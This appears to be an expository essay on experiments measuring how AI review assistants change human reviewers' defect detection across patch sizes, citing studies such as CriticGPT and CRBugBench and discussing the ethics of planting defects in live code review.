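Reviewers in the main experiment can't use AI assistants, but many reviewers now read an AI model's comments on a patch before they write their own. Suppose people working alone catch 60% of the defects in 50-line patches and 30% in 800-line ones. An assistant could raise the detection rate equally at every size, which would leave the 30-point drop unchanged, or it could help most with the large patches, which would make the drop smaller.

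The invented figures below show how each could happen, assuming that reviewers accept every correct comment and that the defects the assistant misses are no harder for people to find than the ones it points out.

| | 50 lines | 800 lines | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| The assistant names 70% of defects at 50 lines and 40% at 800 | 88% | 58% | 30 points |
| The assistant names 60% at both sizes | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
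| The same, but reviewers find only half as many of the other defects as they would alone | 72% | 66% | 6 points |

The 88% is the 70% that the assistant catches plus the 60% of the remaining 30% that reviewers catch. This assistant raises the curve but doesn't flatten it, because its own detection rate also drops by 30 points between the two sizes. An assistant with the same detection rate at both sizes flattens the curve.

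The last row has the flattest curve, but reviewers there catch fewer defects at both patch sizes than in the row above. They have partly stopped searching, which lowers detection most in small patches, where searching would have found more defects. A flatter curve is therefore an improvement only if detection in small patches hasn't dropped.

The measured effect of size also depends on the scale. If detection fell from 88% to 58% with the assistant and from 60% to 30% without it, both drops would be 30 percentage points, but the odds of detection would fall by a factor of 5.3 with the assistant and 3.5 without it. A regression on the odds would suggest that the assistant had made size matter more, so experimenters should also report the detection rates.

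### Three arms and three effects

The experiment needs three conditions, with the same patches in each: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Without the AI-alone condition, nobody could tell whether the people working with the AI had contributed anything.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

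The combined arm also mixes three effects. An assistant can point out defects that the reviewer would have missed. It can draw the reviewer's attention away from a defect by commenting on something else. And when it makes no comment, the reviewer may assume that the code is fine.

A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being flooded with false alarms, starting to ignore the AI's feedback, and then missing real issues. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a survey respondent worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported any problem. These are opinions, but breast screening provides experimental evidence. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms helps when it is accurate, but that people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms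 when it fails. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a mark draws people's search to one area and away from others.

To separate the effects, experimenters can write the assistant's comments themselves and assign them at random. Every reviewer would get the insurer's patch with the `<= 30` error, but with a different AI review:

| The AI review of the refund patch | What it tests |
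|---|---|
| "With exactly 30 days left, this pays nothing, but the rules allow a refund." | New catches |
| "The invoice function could use a clearer name." | Misdirected attention |
| "No problems found." | Misses caused by silence |
| None | Comparison group |

If 40% of the comparison group find the error but only 25% of those who read "No problems found" do, that message has lowered the detection rate by 15 percentage points. A similar test is needed with clean patches, in which the assistant falsely reports a defect, to measure how many reviewers repeat the claim.

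How the assistant presents its opinion may also matter. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a fact-checking assistant. People who saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people on the cases the model got wrong.

### Bugs inserted for an AI critic

An early experiment with all three arms came from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique Python code. Each critique quoted parts of the code and explained what was wrong with them.

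Much of the code contained bugs that paid contractors had inserted:

1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written, adding a subtle bug.
2. The contractor explained the bug in writing, as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.

The third step made the bugs subtler. It also favoured bugs that are hard for AI critics to catch, which should have put them at a disadvantage in any comparison with people.

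Contractors compared four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. They agreed much more often about the known bug than about the other qualities, which is a practical reason to seed defects.

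CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondly because they lacked some knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

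The combined arm used a different set of bugs, natural ones that a contractor had already caught in ChatGPT's code. Reviewers started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could delete, edit or add comments. They deleted comments often but added new ones less often. The results for the three arms were:

| | Coverage of severe problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
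| Human alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as the team | Most |
| Human with CriticGPT | Well above human alone | In between |

The team therefore caught more defects than people alone but also made more false claims. Compared with CriticGPT alone, the team made fewer false claims but didn't catch more defects. Raters preferred the team's critique to the unaided human's in 60% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's to the unaided human's in 63%.

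Someone had already caught every bug in this set, so the result can't show how much a critic helps with bugs that people usually overlook. The code was also short, averaging a few hundred tokens, with no second file to consult. McAleese and colleagues say they did not test long programs or bugs spread over many lines.

An appendix describes a test closer to the question of how quickly reviewers' accuracy falls as code gets more complex. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. Their accuracy fell strongly as the problems got harder. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave no significant help, either with overall accuracy or with how quickly it fell.

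McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage. They had to generate many attempts to get a correct solution to a hard problem, but they generated only one critique of each solution. A critic with more computing power, or a current model, might have done better. The test still illustrates how the code people most need help with may be code the assistant can't follow either.

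### A review that moved people's attention

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested AI assistance on 29 people who had worked as professional developers. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs (75 to 528 lines), each with a Java and a Python version. Most of the issues concerned maintenance, such as duplicated code. Only 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were faults in what the program did.

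Some reviews started from nothing and some from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. Others started from a complete review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written that one themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that it was machine-generated. Each condition had 24 reviews:

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported | Median 50% | Median 50% | Usually 100% |
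| All issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With ChatGPT's review, people reported more issues but no more of the planted ones. Two developers who had not taken part in the experiment rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones found by unaided reviewers averaged 1.8, and the extra ones from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments only suggested explaining some conditions in the code. ChatGPT also missed that a function used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

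ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average. If reviewers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have found about 71% of the issues instead of 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased people towards the places it mentioned, and the narrower spread of comments supports this. The AI's comments influenced what people looked for, much as other reviewers' comments did in Spadini and colleagues' experiment.

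Another possible reason for the 50% is that ChatGPT named mostly issues that reviewers would have found anyway. Its review would then have added little even if they had searched as hard as usual. Tufano and colleagues compared detection of all the planted issues together. Comparing detection of only the issues that ChatGPT missed, with and without its review, would separate the two explanations.

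The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. From the published regression, the odds of reporting a planted issue were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review, but the 95% confidence interval runs from half to twice the odds without it. For reviewers who find 50% of the planted issues alone, that is a range of about 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's review. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the regression has no term for individual reviewers, each of whom judged several issues.

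The complete review shows that people will accept correct comments, but it contained no wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether they can tell the difference. Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, which may mean that most were valid or that reviewers deferred to ChatGPT.

Neither kind of AI review saved time, and both may have slowed reviewers down, though the differences in average time weren't statistically significant. Reviewers had to read and check the AI's comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar problem in a randomised trial at Meta. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, apparently because they felt obliged to check the fixes too. Hiding the fixes behind a click removed the delay. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026)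 surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, and those who used AI review did not report less difficulty in keeping up with pull requests. The survey can't show whether AI review helps, because the busiest teams may use it most.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the AI's. This should keep the AI's comments from misdirecting their search. It should also keep the AI's omissions from affecting the search, if reviewers don't come to rely on the later check. This approach would take more time. The experiment didn't test it, but it would make a good fourth arm.

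### What current agents catch alone

Both experiments used assistants from the GPT-4 generation, and AI reviewers have improved a great deal since. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured this improvement with a benchmark, CRBugBench. Its public part has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a natural defect that somebody later confirmed and fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the code was merged. In the other half, the bug got past review, and the researchers traced it back from a later fix. They checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

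An AI agent reviews each pull request without being told that it contains a bug, and lists its findings in order of severity. Three AI models then check whether any finding matches the known bug. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

Much of that gain came from longer lists of comments. Opus 5 made about six comments per review and Opus 4.6 about two. If only the first comment counts, the published figures average 42% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 4.6, a gap of 6 points instead of 24. The longer list is still useful if people read all of it. But every pull request in CRBugBench has a known bug, so the benchmark can't show how many more false alarms the extra comments brought.

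The detection rate also depends on the benchmark. The strongest agent found only about a third of the known defects in CR-Bench-v2, a similar test by Pereira and colleagues. The agents in Yang and colleagues' study did up to 25.5 points worse on 800 pull requests from one company's private code than on the public ones. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% of the public bugs, but this difference accounted for only about a fifth of the gap.

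Agents also do worse on larger patches. Yang and colleagues measured size as the logarithm of the number of changed lines, in standard deviations, and found an odds ratio of 0.591, so the odds of detection fall by about 41% for each standard deviation increase. An agent with a 72% chance of catching a bug would have about a 60% chance in a pull request one standard deviation larger. Each doubling of changed lines would multiply the odds by 0.77 if one standard deviation were a fourfold increase, or by 0.84 if it were an eightfold increase.

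The regression controlled for several other differences, such as the type of change and whether the bug was visible in the diff. It still shows only an association, because nobody put the same bug into both small and large pull requests. If the association reflects an effect of size, current assistants are more like the one that raised the curve in the invented table than the one that did equally well at both sizes.

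Most of the agents' failures came after they had opened the right file. Across the runs that Yang and colleagues analysed, agents opened the faulty file 96% of the time, commented on it 80% of the time, and named the bug 56% of the time. A human reviewer would therefore often read comments on the faulty file that did not identify the bug. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was meant to do. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, and an assistant that also makes it would not help them catch the bug.

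### Why 82.1% is not a team's score

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two combined 82.1%. No reviewer worked with an agent, so the combined figure does not come from a test of AI-assisted review.

The 50% comes from how the researchers sampled the bugs. They took 500 that human reviewers had caught and 500 that human reviewers had missed. If they had taken 800 and 200, the human rate would have been 80%. They note that their search found similar numbers of both kinds, but those numbers depend on the filters they used and exclude bugs that nobody has found yet.

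The 82.1% counts a bug as caught if either the human or the agent found it separately. Humans get credit for the half they found, and the agent named 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points. A real team would match this only if people still found everything they had found alone and also accepted every correct comment from the agent. Tufano and colleagues' results make the first condition doubtful. The second is more plausible, but the agent's correct comments would be mixed with wrong ones, and the complete review in Tufano and colleagues' study had no wrong comments. Shen and colleagues' study of Claude 5.5 models doesn't test either condition, since it had no human arm.

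CRBugBench also can't show whether larger patches reduce detection more for humans than for agents. Yang and colleagues tested whether humans and agents differ in what makes a bug hard to catch. Humans did relatively better on maintenance problems, and relatively worse on severe bugs and on reliability problems (where the odds ratio is again 0.591). The paper reports no interaction between patch size and reviewer type, but that doesn't show that detection changes with patch size at the same rate for both. Such an interaction would be hard to interpret, because "caught by a human" means only that the bug came from the first set of 500.

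### Testing the slope with people

A direct test would run the nine-group plan twice, once with an assistant and once without. The AI-alone arm needs no human reviewers, and the experimenters can run the agent several times on each patch. They should also spread several of the agent's reviews among the people who see that patch, so that one lucky review doesn't determine the result.

The human arms are expensive because they need many reviews. Detecting the difference between a 30-point fall in detection without help and a 12-point fall with it, as in the invented table, takes about 760 reviews of defective patches. Testing whether size affects delocalised defects more than local ones takes as many. Far fewer would be enough to test whether help raises detection on average, but a study of that size could easily show a benefit without establishing whether help makes the fall smaller.

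By the time the results appear, the assistant may be out of date. Results from reviews with assigned comments would stay useful longer, because they measure how people respond to a correct comment, a distracting one, or none. Suppose that in 800-line patches, reviewers catch the defect 95% of the time when the assistant names it, 20% when it comments on something else, and 15% when it makes no comment. If the assistant names the defect in 50% of patches, comments on something else in 40%, and makes no comment in 10%, reviewers should catch about 57% of the defects. If a newer assistant's rates are 70%, 25% and 5%, they should catch about 72%.

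Researchers could update that forecast for a new assistant by rerunning only the AI-alone arm. The updated forecast would be wrong if people searched less once they learned that the new assistant was better, or if the defects it still missed were the ones people also find hardest. Researchers could check for both by having a small group of reviewers work with the new assistant.

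## Applying an experimental result to everyday code review

A team can use a detection curve to work out how many of its defects get past review only if it also knows how many are in patches of each size. A steep fall in detection at 800 lines matters much more to a team whose AI agent submits 800-line patches every day than to one whose defects are almost all in 50-line patches.

### The weighted miss rate

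The miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate. For all of a team's patches together, it is a weighted average:

overall miss rate = sum over all sizes of (share of defects at that size × miss rate at that size)

Suppose an experiment finds that reviewers miss 30% of defects in small patches and 70% in large ones:

| | 20% of defects in large patches | 50% of defects in large patches |
|---|---|---|
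| Missed in small patches | 80% × 30% = 24% | 50% × 30% = 15% |
| Missed in large patches | 20% × 70% = 14% | 50% × 70% = 35% |
| Overall miss rate | 38% | 50% |

The reviewers are equally good in both columns. The miss rate rises from 38% to 50% only because the mix of patches changes, though a manager who saw this might blame the reviewers. Moving defects back into small patches would reverse the increase. Training could do so only if it cut the miss rate in large patches from 70% to 46%.

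The overall miss rate is the average of the miss rates for small and large patches, weighted by each group's share of defects. That share can differ greatly from the group's share of patches. If a team receives 80 small patches averaging 0.1 defects each and 20 large ones averaging 0.4, each group has eight defects, so the two miss rates get equal weight. With miss rates of 30% for small patches and 70% for large ones, the overall rate is 50%, whereas weighting by patches would give 38%.

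A team can estimate how many defects its patches of each size contained, including those nobody caught, by dividing the number caught by the experiment's detection rate for that size. Suppose its reviewers catch 56 natural defects in small patches and 6 in large ones, and the detection rates are 70% and 30%. There were then about 80 defects in the small patches (56/0.7) and 20 in the large ones (6/0.3). Large patches therefore held about 20% of all the defects but only about 10% of those caught. This is Mills's estimate applied separately to each size, and it also assumes that planted and natural defects are equally easy to find. The figure of 20 is very rough because it is based on only six catches.

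The kinds of defects can change along with the sizes. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) compared AI agents with chatbots at writing statistical code for economics. Using agents eliminated almost all the loud failures, in which a script doesn't run or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, in which it returns a wrong value. Suppose a chatbot leaves 50 failures of each kind, and reviewers miss 10% of the loud ones and 50% of the silent ones, or 30 out of 100 in total. If an agent leaves 25 silent failures and no loud ones, reviewers miss about 12. The miss rate rises from 30% to 50%, but fewer than half as many failures get through.

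A new author model can also change the miss rates, so a team that switches models can't safely update only the weights.

### How large AI-written pull requests are

Published averages suggest that some AI-written pull requests are very large. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five AI agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects, mostly in 2025. The 1,293 they identified as dealing with security added and removed an average of 5,301 lines, compared with 1,556 for the others.

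Neither figure describes a typical pull request, because a few huge changes can dominate an average. If 99 patches have 100 lines each and one imports a library of 500,000 lines, the average is about 5,100. The security figures show signs of this problem. The same paper also reports averages of 2,720 lines for rejected security pull requests and 1,873 for merged ones, or about 2,200 for the two groups combined. If the 5,301-line average also includes the 163 security pull requests that were still open, those would have to average about 27,000 lines. Missing data may also contribute to the mismatch, since the dataset doesn't have line counts for every pull request.

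Percentiles are more useful. A blog post by the company Larridin cites benchmarks from LinearB, another software company, covering more than 8.1 million pull requests. The 75th percentile was 408 lines for AI-assisted pull requests and 157 for unassisted ones. On those numbers, most AI-assisted pull requests fall within the nine-group plan's range of 50 to 800 lines, but the largest do not. Extending the curve to 5,000 lines would be guesswork, particularly as detection in the jEdit experiment was no lower at 490 lines than at 233.

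Estimates of how much AI enlarges patches vary widely. Jellyfish, a company that sells data on software teams, puts the increase at 18% for AI-assisted pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub and, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, found that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%. If all those lines went into pull requests, the average pull request grew to about five times its previous size (8.41/1.65), but many of the lines may never have reached one.

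A team can avoid this uncertainty by sorting its own recent pull requests by size. It should leave out generated files and imported libraries, unless the experiment included them too.

### Longer reviews and lower merge rates

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard carried out the largest recent study of how firms review AI-written code, using data from over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that they used differences in when firms adopted AI tools to compare changes before and after adoption. This removes trends that affected all the firms alike, but not other changes a firm made when it brought in agents.

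After firms adopted agents, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days (Hale 2026, *AI agents are great at writing new code*). *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* (UA.News) reports that reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request and sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests for changes. The number of pull requests grew by 23% and the share of staff who reviewed them by 14%, so the average reviewer probably had somewhat more to do.

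These figures don't suggest that reviewers in general have given up and approve everything, but they don't measure whether detection rose or fell. Reviewers may send back more patches because they catch a larger share of the defects, because there are more defects to catch, or because they dislike the style. The extra days may also be mostly waiting time. In the LinearB data, pull requests from AI agents waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to pick them up, compared with 201 minutes for others.

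Merge rates are no better as a measure of how well reviewers detect defects. Suppose two teams each receive 100 patches, 30 of them defective, and each merges 70. One team may have rejected all 30 defective patches, while the other may have rejected 30 good patches and merged all the defective ones.

Siddiq and colleagues found that projects merged 61.5% of the agents' security pull requests and 77.3% of their other ones. They interpret this partly as closer scrutiny of security work, and reviewers did comment on it more. But most of the gap came from the mix. Siddiq and colleagues divided the pull requests by the length of their descriptions, a rough substitute for patch size:

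| Length of description | Security merged | Others merged | Share of security pull requests | Share of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% | 11% | 34% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% | 14% | 37% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% | 75% | 29% |

Projects merged pull requests with long descriptions much less often, and three-quarters of the security pull requests had long descriptions. If security and non-security pull requests had the same mix of description lengths, the gap of about 16 points between their merge rates would shrink to less than 5, and to less than 1 if both had the non-security mix.

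Some of the pull requests are unlikely to have had a careful review. Half of the non-security ones closed within about seven minutes, whereas participants in the jEdit experiment spent 8.5 minutes on a 31-line patch. The dataset doesn't represent GitHub as a whole, because OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests and a single project received 8,913 of them.

Evidence on the defects that get past review is somewhat reassuring. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from Python projects. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. But the comparison covers only bugs that somebody had found, and the agents dated from 2025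 or earlier. It also doesn't measure how well people reviewed the code, since agents making fewer mistakes could offset reviewers missing more of them.

### How the workplace differs from the experiment

Even with the right weights, the experiment's miss rates may not fit everyday work. Its conditions differ from those of a workplace in ways that push the estimate in opposite directions:

| In the experiment | Likely error if a team uses the result directly |
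|---|---|
| Reviewers know that researchers will examine their work | Too few misses |
| Reviewers are new to the codebase | Too many misses, especially of delocalised defects |
| One person reviews each patch | Too many misses if several people review at work, too few if nobody does |
| No tests follow the review | Too many defects reaching users, though the miss rate for review may be right |
| Reviewers must deal with a patch of any size | Too many misses in large patches |

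Reviewers who know researchers are watching will probably read more carefully than they would on a busy afternoon. Volunteers may also be unusual. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, reported that more developers were declining to join its experiment on coding speed because they didn't want to work without AI. A review experiment that bans AI assistants could lose the same people. Those who remained would be more used to reading code unaided, so the experiment would probably overestimate how much a typical reviewer catches alone.

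An experiment on reviewers new to a codebase can understate how many defects a company's own engineers would catch, because engineers who know the code should find some delocalised defects that newcomers would miss. This advantage may shrink if agents write most of the program and the engineers no longer know it well.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same defects. If each misses 70% of the defects in large patches, and their misses are independent, together they miss 49%. In small patches, where each misses 30%, together they miss 9%. If they miss exactly the same defects, the second review catches nothing new. Each may also read less carefully because the other is there. But Duma and colleagues found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub sample got no review at all. If 40% of a team's defects are in patches that nobody reads,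 and reviewers miss 38% of the rest, the overall miss rate is about 63%.

Tests that run after review can catch some of the defects that reviewers miss, because they may be stricter than the tests the reviewer saw or may run the new code together with other recent changes. According to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*, the testing company CircleCI found that only 70.8% of builds succeeded, a five-year low. Automatic checks therefore stop a lot of code, but many of those failures may be crashes that no reviewer would have had to find. A team can estimate the share of defects that reaches users by multiplying the reviewers' miss rate by the share of missed defects that later tests also miss. If reviewers miss 50% of defects and the tests catch a third of those, about 33% get through.

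Reviewers at work can also refuse to read an 800-line patch and ask for smaller ones. The open-source project Pi goes further and automatically closes pull requests from contributors who aren't already trusted, according to *The Final Bottleneck*. Suppose half of a team's defects are in large patches, where reviewers miss 70% of them, and half are in small patches, where they miss 30%. If reviewers send back enough large patches to move half of the defects in them into small ones, the overall miss rate falls from 50% to 40%. This estimate may be optimistic, since di Biase and colleagues found no clear benefit from splitting a patch of about 100 lines. Splitting also won't help much with a delocalised defect if its two halves end up in different patches.

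Nobody knows how large these effects are, so it would be a mistake to assume they cancel out. A team could calculate a cautious estimate and a hopeful one, and check whether they lead to different decisions. The measured drop in detection from small to large patches could also be biased. Knowledge of the codebase probably matters more in large patches, and so does the extra attention that comes from being watched, because an unobserved reviewer has more to skip.

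### Planting defects in live review

An organisation could check the estimate by planting defects in the pull requests that its own staff review. The reviewers would be working with their real codebase, deadlines and colleagues. But the organisation would have to deceive them about their work and put faulty code close to a product that customers use.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota showed what can go wrong when reviewers are tested without their consent. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel's maintainers to study whether they would accept them. They asked neither the maintainers nor the university's ethics board first. The board ruled afterwards that the study was not research on human subjects, although its purpose was to see how people would respond.

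In April 2021, further patches from the same research group led Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, to suspect another experiment and stop accepting contributions from the entire university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university, according to a report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. The great majority were correct, though 39 needed fixing. Much of the burden therefore fell on maintainers who had never agreed to take part and on university staff and students who had nothing to do with the study.

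In their apology, the researchers said they hadn't asked the maintainers for permission because asking would have put them on the lookout. That is a real difficulty, but people can consent to a programme without knowing which patches it affects. A company could tell reviewers that a few pull requests over the next six months will contain planted defects, and let anyone decline without their manager finding out. Reviewers may be more alert at first, which would make the result somewhat too favourable. The person who submits each altered patch should also agree, because colleagues may otherwise blame them for the mistake. In an open-source project, the maintainers must consent themselves, since a company that uses their software can't do it for them.

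The company should limit its use of planted defects. It might plant them in no more than 2% of pull requests, give each reviewer at most one a month, and leave out urgent repairs and code that could endanger people. It should count the time reviewers spend on them as paid work and allow for it in deadlines.

No planted defect should be able to reach the product, even if everyone forgets about it. The Minnesota study relied on the researchers to warn the maintainers before they merged a flawed patch, but a technical block is much safer. The company can require a final automatic check before any merge that rejects every patch on a private list of altered ones. The check has to run on all pull requests, because running it only on altered patches would reveal which ones they are. It also has to stop colleagues from copying the faulty code into other work. As soon as the review ends, the coordinator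 tells the reviewer about the defect and replaces the patch with the correct version, which then gets its own review.

Finally, managers should never see individual results. Weinberg's 1971 proposal included using planted defects to assess programmers, but a manager can learn very little about one person from a few reviews. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of defects in the long run and gets six altered patches in a year. They have an 18% chance of catching two or fewer and a 23% chance of catching five or six. A manager could easily mistake this luck for a difference in skill. Reviewers who feared for their jobs would also have good reason to object to everything. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of management should hold the records, publish results only for large groups, and delete the names when the programme ends.

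These limits make live seeding slow. A company that altered 2% of its 400 monthly pull requests would get eight seeded reviews a month. To distinguish a 60% detection rate in small patches from a 40% rate in large ones, it would need about 95 seeded reviews at each size, which would take two years. By then, the agents that write the code would probably have changed several times.

Live seeding is better suited to checking the overall catch rate. After one year, the company would have 96 reviews, and if reviewers caught 60% of the planted defects, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. The company could compare this with the laboratory curve's prediction for the same defects and patch sizes. A prediction of 80% would be too optimistic for that company. A prediction of 62% would give it more reason to trust the curve, although overestimates at some patch sizes could still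 have cancelled out underestimates at others.
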